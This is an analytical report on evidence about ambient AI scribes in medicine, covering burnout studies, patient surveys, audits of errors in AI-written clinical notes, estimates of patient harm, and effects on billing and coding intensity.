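*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) combined three before-and-after studies of burnout: the six-system study, the Mass General Brigham survey and a study of 84 paediatric clinicians. The pooled odds ratio was 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86; 95% prediction interval 0.06 to 3.82). An odds ratio of 1 would mean that scribes made no difference to burnout, and only the prediction interval includes 1.

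The confidence interval gives a range for the average effect across settings like those studied, while the prediction interval gives a range for the effect in one new setting, such as a hospital about to buy a scribe. If half of a hospital's clinicians are burned out, the confidence interval implies that burnout would fall, on average, to between 20% and 46%. The prediction interval implies that burnout at that particular hospital could end up anywhere from 6% to 79%.

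Both intervals are calculated on the logarithm of the odds ratio:

confidence interval = *m* ± *t*ₖ₋₁ × *s*

prediction interval = *m* ± *t*ₖ₋₂ × √(*s*² + *τ*²)

Here *m* is the pooled estimate, *s* its standard error, *τ*² the variance in true effects between settings, and *k* the number of studies. The multiplier *t* is larger when there are fewer studies. With three studies, it is 4.3 for the confidence interval and 12.7 for the prediction interval.

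The prediction interval is wide because there were only three studies, not because they disagreed; the estimated *τ*² was only 0.007. If ten studies had produced the same *m*, *s* and *τ*², the multiplier would have been 2.3 and the interval about 0.32 to 0.69. Three studies are too few to predict the result of the next one, so the published interval doesn't show that scribes fail to reduce burnout in some hospitals.

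Neither interval accounts for bias. None of the three studies had a control group, so they may agree because they share the same flaws. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the burnout evidence as low, but they understate the problem of missing answers. They report a 62% response rate for the study by You and colleagues, where the rates were between 11% and 30%. They also say the six-system study had complete EHR data, although it used no EHR data.

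Their separate estimate for work exhaustion, a fall of 0.35 points, includes the UCLA and Wisconsin trials and a study of software that drafts replies to patients' messages, so it isn't an estimate for scribes alone. The two trials both found less exhaustion with a scribe, and they are better evidence than either pooled result. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* also gives randomised trials more weight than uncontrolled studies.

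### Does relief count if few minutes are saved?

Burnout is partly a feeling, so a doctor who feels less exhausted has benefited even if the logs hardly change. Rebecca Mishuris of Mass General Brigham, quoted in MDLinx's *AI scribes promised to reduce EHR burden* (2026), thinks the modest time savings are unlikely to explain the whole fall in burnout. The work may also have become easier. One surgeon in the Mass General Brigham pilot described editing drafts as "somewhat mindless work" that took less thought than writing a note from scratch hours later. In interviews after the Wisconsin trial, ten clinicians described less stress and more attention to patients, and nearly all said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if they lost the software.

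Relief may also save the employer money. Robert Wachter, chair of the department of medicine at UCSF, told KFF Health News that health systems are considering the cost of recruiting and keeping doctors. Olson and colleagues cite estimates of $800,000 to $1.3 million for each physician who leaves. At $600 a month per licence, avoiding one $800,000 departure would cover 111 licences for a year.

The main objection is that a doctor can like a scribe without being more likely to stay. At Mass General Brigham, the share of respondents who intended to leave rose from 24.9% to 27.2% after 42 days. Among those who answered at 84 days, it fell from 28.3% to 26.6%. Neither these changes nor the small increases in fulfilment were statistically significant. If burnout really fell by 21 points, one might expect fewer people to plan to leave. Relief could also fade once the tool is no longer new, and none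 of these surveys went beyond three months.

But these results don't rule out a worthwhile effect on retention. Preventing one departure for every 111 licences would reduce the share who leave by 0.9 percentage points, far too little for a survey of 265 people to detect. To detect an effect that small, hospitals will need personnel records covering several years and many more clinicians.

The trials make it likely that the relief is real, but its size is uncertain because they weren't blinded. A hospital that wants to make its doctors' work less unpleasant and can afford the licences has a good enough reason to buy scribes, though this evidence doesn't justify budgeting for lower turnover.

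### Asking patients

Clinicians' opinions of patient experience are a poor substitute for patients' own. In the six-system study, clinicians' ratings of their ability to give patients undivided attention rose from 6.5 to 8.6 out of ten. Clinicians in the Hawaii pilot also felt more attentive, but their patients' ratings barely changed. The six-system paper reports that notes became easier for patients to understand, but no patient was asked. According to the slides by Olson and colleagues, this result came from asking clinicians whether their notes were as complete as they wanted.

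Researchers at Wisconsin invited, in random order, 856 people who had seen a clinician in the trial to a video interview about AI. Of these, 54 expressed interest and 20 (2.3%) took part. Afshar and Baumann report that these patients found clinicians more attentive, explanations clearer and notes more readable. Random invitations do little to make the sample representative when 98% of those invited don't take part, and people who agree to such an interview may be unusually comfortable with technology. The interviews can show what patients notice, but they can't show how common each view is.

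In their Dutch general-practice study, Van Linschoten and colleagues recruited more broadly, inviting nearly all the patients whose GP used the scribe. The exceptions included emergency patients and patients with a language barrier, for whom a scribe may well work less reliably. The researchers interviewed 48 of the 75 patients who initially agreed.

Surveys can reach more people but have similar problems. *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes* (Shah, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,202 replies at Stanford. Of the respondents, 70.1% found the scribe helpful and 73.6% wanted their clinician to use it again. The response rate is unknown, and 60% of respondents were 70 or older. The survey went only to patients whose visit had been recorded, which excluded anyone who had refused recording.

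In Singapore, Tan and colleagues got answers from 39 of 45 eligible patients, and 69.2% of the respondents felt that their doctor had focused on them more. The response rate was excellent, but the patients came from the clinics of only four doctors and had to compare the visit with their memory of earlier ones.

Consent figures are an even weaker measure of what patients want. At Wisconsin, 99.92% of patients agreed to the recording and 22 declined. At Stanford, where patients could also refuse, 18.9% of respondents whose visits had been recorded said they would not want the scribe next time. The hospitals and patients differ, but some people probably agree in the consulting room because refusing is awkward.

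To find out whether scribes improve visits, hospitals can compare how patients rate clinicians with and without a scribe, as the follow-up to the UCLA trial does. They should include patients who refused the recording, since the offer itself may have affected the visit. They can also ask patients at the end, in a separate question the clinician never sees, whether they would want to be recorded again.

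## Counting errors and harm in AI-written notes

Patients can rate how well a doctor listened, but few can tell whether the note of the visit is accurate, so evaluators have to compare notes with what people said in the room. Published audits have found errors in anywhere from 9% to 97% of AI-written notes. Scribes differ in quality, but much of that range may come from differences in how auditors counted errors.

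### How to audit a set of notes

1. Draw notes at random from all visits where the scribe ran, including those where the clinician threw the draft away. Discarded drafts are probably worse than average.
2. Obtain the recording, the AI draft and the signed note. The scribe's own transcript is a poor substitute for the recording, because it repeats anything the speech recognition misheard.
3. Define the types of error, with examples, before anyone starts reading.
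4. Grade severity separately, by what could happen if nobody corrected the error.
5. Decide who judges. The clinician who saw the patient knows what happened but has to rely on memory. Outside reviewers can check every sentence against the recording, but they don't know what the clinician saw or felt. Two people should judge each note independently, so that the evaluator can report how often they agree.
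6. Give the same reviewers notes that people wrote about the same consultations, without telling them which are which.
7. Choose a denominator: notes, sentences or clinical facts.

The error types below are adapted from a scheme in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), which is also the source of the last example. The other examples come from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026).

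| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Something clinically relevant came up but isn't in the note | The clinician says the illness is probably gastroenteritis, and the note gives no diagnosis |
| Fabrication | Nothing in the consultation supports the statement | The note of a telephone call describes a physical examination |
| Wrong detail | The note covers the right topic but gets it wrong | The patient recalls a blood sugar result of about 7.7%, and the note gives 7.0% |
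| Wrong attribution | The fact is right but belongs to someone else | The note records a grandmother's breast cancer as the mother's |
| Misplaced or irrelevant text | The statement is true but doesn't belong there | The note dwells on steroid injections that don't matter to the visit |

### Per sentence, per fact or per note

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had two doctors compare each of 450 AI-written notes with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. GPT-4, a model from 2023, wrote nearly all of the notes. The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

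The average note had 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones, so omissions were nine times as common. Those percentages differ by only a little over a factor of two because omissions were measured as a share of the sentences in the transcripts, which had almost four times as many sentences as the notes.

A rate per sentence also sounds much lower than a rate per note. If errors fall at random, then

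share of notes with at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

where *p* is the error rate per sentence and *n* is the number of sentences in a note. With *p* = 1.47% and 29 sentences per note, 35% of notes would contain a hallucination. The share would be lower if the errors clustered in a few bad notes.

Rates per clinical fact can mislead in the same way. The review *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites one study that found errors in 70% of notes and another in which scribes omitted or got wrong 26.3% of key clinical elements. The second rate is lower, but it can mean that more notes contain errors. If a note should contain ten such elements and each independently has a 26.3% chance of being missing or wrong, about 95% of notes will have at least one error.

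Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. They classified 44% of hallucinations and 16.7% of omissions as major, and concluded that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. This is true of a single error, but the notes contained more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84).

The 1.47% figure is an average across 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, so it is also not the error rate of any product. A single failed experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. One of the best set-ups produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes, but the team had improved its prompts by repeatedly testing them on the same consultations, so it would probably do worse on new ones. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI and were testing the company's own prompts.

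### An audit of three commercial scribes

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published an audit of three unnamed commercial scribes. They ran the same 142 consultations through each product: 57 recordings of UK primary care clinicians with actors as patients, 45 simulated US clinic visits and 40 scenarios they wrote themselves. Two products received replayed audio. The third received transcripts and produced each note in two formats, so the audit covers 565 notes (one consultation had a note from only one product).

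A language model searched every note 12 times, 11 times each for a particular kind of mistake and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two models from different developers then checked each of these against the full transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, interval 27.0% to 35.6%) had at least one. The searches sometimes found the same mistake more than once, so the 618 findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors, but the duplicates don't affect the share of notes with an error.

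The largest group, 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. One note listed half the paracetamol dose the clinician had prescribed. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another 93 findings were invented names or sexes. One note called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

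Some of these mistakes would be less likely in a hospital, where the scribe can often take the patient's name, sex and visit date from the patient record, which the researchers did not give the products. The share of notes with an error falls to 24.8% if invented identities and dates are not counted. The result also depends on the mix of consultations, since the share ranged from 13.5% in one set of invented scenarios to 43.4% in the UK recordings. No real patients took part, and real consultations tend to be longer and messier.

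Fox and colleagues work at Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools and may benefit if buyers worry about errors. They used none of its commercial products in the audit. They released their prompts and all 618 findings but withheld the notes, so outsiders can rerun the method but can't recheck the figures for each product.

### How the reviewer's instructions change the count

The researchers then had the same model review a fifth of the notes again, covering 1,295 of the proposed errors, and changed only the instructions. Under the strict instructions, the model was to reject a proposed error if it was clinically unimportant, if the note's content was a reasonable inference, or if the model was uncertain. Under the lenient instructions, it was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

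| Reviewer | Proposed errors confirmed | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, strict instructions | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| Model 2, strict instructions | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Both models and a tie-breaker, strict instructions | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Model 1, lenient instructions | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

The effect on the error rate follows from a simple product:

errors counted per note = errors proposed per note × share confirmed.

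These notes had 11.3 proposed errors each, so the strict version of Model 1 counts about one error per note and the lenient version counts 8.9, even though the scribes' work is the same. If a vendor quotes an error rate of 5%, it may have a very good product or a reviewer that counts very little as an error, and a buyer can't tell which without seeing the reviewer's instructions.

The strict count estimates how many notes contain an error that is hard to dispute, while the lenient one estimates how many notes a careful colleague would want to change. They measure different things, so neither is the true count, and auditors should publish both. Two sensible audits would usually differ by less than these counts do, since Fox and colleagues chose instructions near opposite extremes. The difference between the two models is more worrying. With identical strict instructions, Model 2 flagged twice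 as many notes as Model 1, so an auditor could double the measured error rate just by switching models.

Judging every product by the same standard helps, but the ranking can still change with how strict that standard is. Under strict review, reviewers confirmed 4.5 times as large a share of proposed errors for the worst product as for the best. Under lenient review, the ratio was only 1.2, and the two worse products swapped places.

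Human reviewers also vary. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study of its own product in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2% of the same notes. In their own audit, a physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the researchers had also included 13 findings that the models had rated important and then rejected. The clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. The models may have been much stricter than doctors would be, or the clinicians may have tended to agree with anything flagged.

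### Why other audits find different errors

Biro and colleagues turned 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. Medical residents read the doctor's part aloud to two commercial scribes while researchers read the patient's, and the residents then looked for errors in the draft notes. They found 127 errors in 31 of 44 notes (70%). The two products made almost the same number of errors, 66 and 61, but omissions made up 83% of the first product's errors and 54% of the second's.

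In the audit by Fox and colleagues, only 23% of errors were omissions, but scribes may have left out more in 2026 than this share suggests. Deciding whether a fact should have been in the note takes judgement, so a strict reviewer can nearly always find a reason to reject a proposed omission. The models confirmed 6.1% of the omissions that the dedicated search proposed, compared with 24.6% of the fabrications. If they had confirmed omissions at the same rate as fabrications, that search would have produced about 316 confirmed omissions instead of 78. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the models had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, where a hurried reader might not look.

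Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 physicians at UC Davis to rate drafts from their own visits in July and August 2024. Of the audits in the table below, this one had the most realistic setting. The physicians typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit, and the form took a median of 38 seconds, so they may have missed errors that a reviewer with a recording would find. They found omissions in 18% of 356 drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 5.3% of drafts, they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain when that was never part of the plan.

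In a small orthopaedic study, *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, 6 of 68 AI notes (8.8%) received low scores because of critical inaccuracies.

| Audit | Consultations | Who judged | Notes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* | Orthopaedic visits | Physicians | 8.8% (critical inaccuracies) |
| Taylor and colleagues | Real clinic visits | The physicians who saw the patients | 32% (any concern); 5.3% (serious) |
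| Fox and colleagues, strict | Replayed or invented | Language models with transcripts | 31.3% |
| Biro and colleagues | Scripts based on real visits | Residents who had read the doctor's part | 70% |
| Fox and colleagues, lenient | A fifth of the same notes | A language model with transcripts | 96.5% |

A hospital can't use this table to choose a product or to tell whether scribes are improving. To measure a trend, someone would have to apply one method to the same consultations with each new software version.

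### Do doctors write more accurate notes?

Doctors also leave things out and get things wrong, so an error rate for AI notes is of little use in judging safety without a rate for the notes they replace. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and physician notes using 97 recorded visits from customers of Suki, a scribe vendor whose employees took part in the study. Specialists also wrote a note for each visit, and two clinicians rated both notes without knowing which was which. They reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the specialists' notes (*p* = 0.01).

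The difference of 11 percentage points is more useful than either figure alone, because the same reviewers applied the same standard to both kinds of note. Reviewers who find hallucinations in a fifth of doctors' notes are probably counting some reasonable inferences as hallucinations. However, the *p*-value overstates the evidence for a difference. It matches a calculation that treats the two reviewers' ratings of each note as independent. Counting each note once would give a *p*-value of about 0.08.

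Unlike doctors writing ordinary clinic notes, the physicians hadn't been at the visits and worked from the recording and transcript. They may have been more careful than a doctor at the end of a full clinic, but they couldn't add details that only someone in the room would have seen. A single physician wrote all the notes in each specialty, so one unusually good or bad writer could shift the result.

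The reviewers rated the AI notes as more thorough (4.22 against 3.80 out of five) but less succinct and slightly less accurate. They still preferred the AI note more often, by 47% to 39%. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* found a similar trade-off in 18 pairs of notes, where the AI notes scored higher on thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94) and slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). But Fox and colleagues cite a study of 11 scribes and five standardised cases, by Reddy and colleagues, in which 30 blinded raters scored AI notes below human notes on every aspect of quality. It is therefore still unclear whether scribes make the average note better or worse, though fabrication may well be more common in AI notes.

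Such quality scores can also be unreliable. All three studies used versions of the same questionnaire, PDQI-9. In an older study of emergency department notes that Fox and colleagues cite, two ratings of the same note had a correlation of only 0.07.

### Using a language model to score notes

The Wisconsin team used a language model to score 7,966 randomly sampled notes, far more than doctors could read. Afshar and Baumann report average scores of 4.44 for accuracy, 4.57 for thoroughness and 3.97 for synthesis, or how well the notes pulled information together. The model found stigmatising language in 12 notes.

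Notes can average 4.44 even when many of them are poor. If 72% of notes scored 5 and 28% scored 3, the average would be 4.44 and the standard deviation 0.90, close to the 0.93 that the team reports. The share of notes with low scores is therefore more informative about safety than the average is.

The thoroughness score may be less reliable than the accuracy score. Fox and colleagues describe a companion paper that tested language models on notes with known errors. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at recognising notes with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 at recognising notes with something missing. Having a model list the facts in the transcript and check each against the note worked better, but one version of this method still caught only 24.6% of the notes with an omission. Hospitals that use automated scoring should have people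 check a sample of notes for omissions.

### From an error in the draft to harm

An error in a draft harms a patient only if the clinician misses it and it leads to worse care. Roughly,

harmful errors per visit = serious errors per draft × share missed on review × share of those that cause harm.

Taylor and colleagues estimate that 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error. There is little direct evidence on how many of these errors clinicians miss when they review the drafts. The review *For the record* cites a study of speech-recognition notes in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, so about 12% of them remained. If clinicians also missed 12% of serious errors in scribe drafts, 0.65% of signed notes would contain one, or 6,500 per million visits. If one in 100 of those caused harm, there would be 65 harmful errors per million visits. The one-in-100 figure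 is a guess, and the 12% may be too low for scribes, because review catches some kinds of error more easily than others.

A doctor can spot a strange sentence just by reading the draft. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch draft that turned the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient "reports no fun". A plausible but wrong dose is harder to notice. Omissions may be the hardest, since the clinician has to remember what is missing. Biro and colleagues point out that this gets harder when clinicians review their notes after seeing several more patients.

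### What edits show

Hospitals can compare drafts with signed notes to see what clinicians change. In the UC Davis pilot, vendor data on 960 notes showed that physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of notes untouched. Physicians may have read the untouched notes and found nothing to change, since they had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. The physician who changed 1.9% may have had excellent drafts or may barely have checked them, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell which.

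In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) analysed 713 edited passages in 200 notes at UC Irvine. Tests, procedures and other orders appeared in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Only 7.2% involved tone or degree of certainty, so clinicians do much more than polish the language. In one passage, a clinician changed "Keppra one pump" twice a day to 500 mg of the epilepsy drug twice a day. But the researchers chose only notes that clinicians had edited, so these figures don't show how often drafts need correction. Some edits also add information that nobody said aloud, which a scribe couldn't have recorded.

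Drafts may also sound too certain. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, studied passages that clinicians had reworded in 62,811 note sections. In 4,803 sections, clinicians added hedging words such as "possibly" to passages that had none, and in 3,135 they removed all such words. The researchers counted "or" and "if" as hedging words, though these often have nothing to do with doubt about a diagnosis, so the true difference between additions and removals could be larger or smaller.

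Edits show only the errors that clinicians caught. If the share of edited words falls over a year, the drafts may have improved or clinicians may be checking less carefully. Fox and colleagues cite a workshop run by the UK medicines regulator, where participants warned of a "reliance bias", in which clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. Less checking could cancel out improvements in the software. If the share of drafts with a serious error fell from 5% to 2%, but the share of those errors that clinicians missed rose from 10% to 30%, the share of signed notes with a serious error would rise from 0.5% to 0.6%.

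To measure how many errors clinicians miss, researchers could plant known errors in draft notes from simulated consultations and count how many remain after review. They should test both new users and clinicians who have used a scribe for a year, working at the speed of a normal clinic. None of these audits did this, and Fox and colleagues call such a study the obvious next step.

### What users report

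Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, looked for warning signs in comments that physicians at UCSF submitted through Abridge's app. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 physicians used the scribe in 50,123 visits and left 467 comments. The researchers removed groups of comments unrelated to safety, which left 390. The largest remaining group, 72 comments (18.5%), concerned medication, including wrong doses and misspelled drug names. Fox and colleagues also found that medication was a common source of error, so clinicians have good reason to check medication details first.

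These comments can show what kinds of error occur but not how often. Only 55 physicians left any, and one of them wrote 151. A single sleep specialist appears to have written most of a group of 67 comments about sleep medicine, so the size of that group isn't evidence that scribes do especially badly in that field.

A lack of comments is also weak evidence that a note was correct, because physicians can fix an error without reporting it. When a team at UC Davis asked physicians to rate drafts, the physicians had concerns about 32% of them. Commenting was optional at UCSF, and physicians there commented on 0.93% of drafts. If the UCSF drafts were equally good, physicians commented on only about 3% of the drafts that had a problem.

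### When nobody reports serious harm

The UCLA trial's limit of about one serious event in 5,000 visits comes from a short calculation, based on no reported serious events in about 15,250 scribed visits. If serious events occur independently with probability *p* per visit, the chance of seeing none in *n* visits is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

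(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* = 3/15,250 ≈ 0.0002.

That is 200 per million visits. A health system with two million scribed visits a year could have 400 serious events a year, and this would still be consistent with the trial's result. At the illustrative rate of 65 per million, a trial of this size would have a 37% chance of recording no events.

The correct *n* is the number of visits in which physicians used the scribe. Most of the 48,349 visits in the two scribe groups involved no scribe, so using that total would give a limit that is too low, 62 per million. The same formula applies to small audits, although the shortcut 3/*n* is less exact. Asgari and colleagues found no major omissions in 25 notes from one of their best set-ups, which is compatible with a rate of up to 11% of notes.

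The limit of 200 per million also assumes that someone noticed every event and linked it to the note. If people notice and link only a share *q* of events, the limit becomes 3/(*qn*). With *q* = 10%, it rises to about 2,000 per million, or 1 in 500. Some harm would also come too late for a two-month trial to record. An allergy recorded in error, for example, might cause no harm until the patient needs the drug years later.

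Doctors' own notes cause harm too, so the most useful figure would be the difference in the rate of harm between visits with and without a scribe. If serious events occurred in 100 per million visits without a scribe and 200 per million with one, a trial would need about 235,000 visits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if staff noticed every event. The UCLA trial had about a tenth as many in each group. Evidence on rare, serious harm will therefore probably have to come from incident reports and other monitoring after hospitals adopt a scribe.

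## Measuring effects on billing and health spending

Even an accurate note can cost patients and insurers money if it supports a higher bill than the clinician would otherwise have sent. Researchers with a good comparison group can measure fairly easily whether scribes raise bills, but finding out why is much harder.

### How a fuller note can raise a bill

In the United States, clinicians bill office visits by level, which depends on either how complex the clinician's decisions were or the total length of the visit. The level is the last digit of the billing code, which runs from 99202 to 99205 for new patients and from 99211 to 99215 for established ones. For office visits, coding intensity usually means the share billed at level 4 or 5.

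Suppose a patient comes in with a cough, and the doctor also finds high blood pressure and raises the dose of a drug. If the doctor is in a hurry and writes up only the cough, the note probably supports level 3. A scribe's note on the same care would also include the blood pressure and the new dose, which could support level 4.

Medicare prices these services in relative value units (RVUs). *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) lists the physician's work in an established patient's visit as 1.30 units at level 3 and 2.80 at level 5. At Medicare's 2025 rate of about $32 a unit, Medicare pays $42 for that work at level 3 and $91 at level 5, and adds a payment for the practice's costs.

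### Four explanations for higher bills

| Explanation | What happens | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| More care | Clinicians deal with more problems or spend longer with patients | Recordings show more problems discussed; more tests or treatment follow |
| Corrected under-billing | Care stays the same, and bills that used to be too low catch up with it | Recordings support a higher level than the old bills and the same level as the new ones |
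| Over-billing | Care stays the same, and bills go beyond it | Recordings support a lower level than the new bills |
| Unrelated trend | Bills would have risen without the scribe | Non-adopters' bills rise as much, or adopters' bills were already rising |

A randomised trial or a good difference-in-differences study can deal with the unrelated trend. To separate the other three, professional coders would have to listen to a sample of visits and decide which level each one supports, without knowing what the clinician billed or whether a scribe wrote the note. Then

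effect on billed level = effect on supported level + effect on the gap between billed and supported level.

For example, suppose visits without a scribe support an average billing level of 3.7, but clinicians bill 3.5. With a scribe, visits support 3.8, but clinicians bill 3.9. The billed level is 0.4 higher with the scribe, of which 0.1 comes from more care, 0.2 from corrected under-billing and 0.1 from over-billing. Evaluators should also report how many visits were billed too high and how many too low, because the two can cancel out in an average.

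The coders need recordings because, if they saw only the note, a padded note would appear to support the higher bill. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. A trial would also need recordings from the control group, so researchers could record visits in both groups, with patients' consent, and give the scribe's drafts to clinicians in only one. They would have to arrange storage in advance, because insurers' claims data can arrive months later and the health network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps its scribe recordings for only 30 days.

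Of the four, only over-billing is improper, but correcting under-billing also raises spending. The Peterson Health Technology Institute expects AI-assisted coding to raise costs even if the codes are accurate.

### Six health systems and no comparison group

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* shows how easily a trend can look like an effect of scribes. The company, which sells health data analysis, chose six large health systems that had publicly announced they were adopting scribes and looked at their claims from 2018 to 2024. The share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by roughly 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 for established patients.

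The study had no comparison group, and most of the period it covered came before scribes were in wide use. Trilliant Health says adoption sped up in the last two years or so. The billing rules also changed in January 2021. Before then, a visit's billing level depended more on how much of the patient's history and examination the clinician had documented. After the change, a new patient's visit for a complicated problem could therefore qualify for a higher level despite a short write-up, with or without a scribe.

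Earlier research by Trilliant Health found that the share of physician office visits nationally billed as 99214, the level 4 code for established patients, rose from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023, or 1.3 points a year. At that rate, it would rise 7.8 points over six years. The six systems' average rise for established patients was 9.1 points, so the national trend could account for all but 1.3 points of that increase. This comparison is crude because the national figure covers only one code and includes practices that use scribes.

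The rise is also probably too large for scribes alone to explain if the six systems used them in about a fifth of visits, as Vanderbilt did in its first months. To produce the average rise of 9.1 points, scribes would have to raise the high-level share by 45 points in those visits. For new patients, where the average rise was 17 points, they would have to add 85 points to a share that was already 48% in 2018, which is impossible. Much heavier use would make the required effect less implausible, but scribes can't have caused the part of the rise that came before they arrived.

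A better study could use the same kind of claims data:

1. Start after the 2021 rule change, preferably a year or more later, so that clinicians have had time to get used to the new rules.
2. Find out when clinicians in each system actually got the scribe, since a press release may come months earlier or later.
3. Choose similar systems that had not yet adopted one, and compare the change in both groups for patients of similar age and health.
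4. Plot the gap between the groups for each quarter before and after adoption.

If the share of high-level visits rose from 62% to 66% among adopters and from 61% to 64% in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be one percentage point rather than four.

Trilliant Health concludes that the rise probably reflects more thorough documentation and is unlikely to be fraud, since fraud would require some sort of conspiracy across unrelated health systems. That argument is weak because many systems buy the same few products, so one product that suggests slightly high billing levels could raise bills at many of them without any conspiracy. Allison Oakes, Trilliant's chief research officer, makes a similar point in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*, saying that the outcome depends on how the tools are "tuned".

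### The $2.3 billion estimate

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association has published much more alarming figures. According to its *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, AI coding tools may account for about $663 million of inpatient spending, and more aggressive coding for at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending. The figures come from Blue Health Intelligence, a data company licensed by the association. The association's member insurers pay these bills, so they have an interest in showing that the bills are too high.

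Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, describe the inpatient analysis. Insurers usually pay hospitals a fixed price per admission, which is higher if the claim lists certain complications or other illnesses. The researchers called such admissions complex and compared spending in 2024–25 with what it would have been if the share of complex admissions had stayed at its 2022–23 level. In simplified form,

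extra spending = admissions × rise in complex share × extra price of a complex admission.

They estimate that coding accounted for about a fifth of the 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024.

This method attributes the whole rise in complex admissions to coding, even if some patients really were sicker. It also doesn't show whether AI caused the change in coding. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association cites one hospital whose complexity rating rose by 6.7% after it announced a switch to AI, against 0.9% at other hospitals in the same state, but one hospital is weak evidence. The report by Wennberg and colleagues lists hospital systems that announced they were adopting AI, but doesn't compare their bills with those of non-adopters. It relies largely on timing, and the timing of the rise doesn't match AI adoption very well. In the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth,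 the complex share rose from 46.8% in spring 2022 to 59.8% in early 2025. More than half of that rise had happened by the end of 2023, and the researchers describe 2022 and 2023 as a period before significant AI adoption.

They also argue that the concentration of growth in a tenth of hospitals suggests something unusual was happening there. But they chose those hospitals for their fast growth, and the top tenth of any group will look unusual. The analysis included hospitals with as few as 500 admissions over three years, or about 42 a quarter. At a hospital that small, the share would typically differ by about 11 percentage points between two quarters by chance. The share varies much less at larger hospitals, so chance probably explains only part of the 13-point rise.

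The method covers only inpatient claims, so the outpatient figure, which makes up 72% of the total, must come from a different calculation. The $2.3 billion also covers software that searches laboratory results and old notes for diagnoses to bill, so it is not an estimate for scribes alone.

The strongest evidence of over-billing in the study concerns anaemia after childbirth. At hospitals where this diagnosis grew by more than 30%, it rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity admissions, while blood transfusions, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association objects, in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), that doctors often treat this anaemia with iron or just monitor it. The hospitals had also started well below the others, where the share was 7.9%. Correcting earlier under-billing could therefore explain nearly half of the rise, but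 not why they ended up so far above the other hospitals.

One insurer checked patients' charts at a hospital system where the anaemia diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions. Fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. If the audited cases were typical, less than 4.7% of admissions had a valid diagnosis, so most of the increase was over-billing. The insurer chose an extreme case and used its own obstetrician, so the result is weak evidence about other hospitals. It is also weak evidence about scribes, since diagnosing anaemia depends more on a blood test than on anything a patient says.

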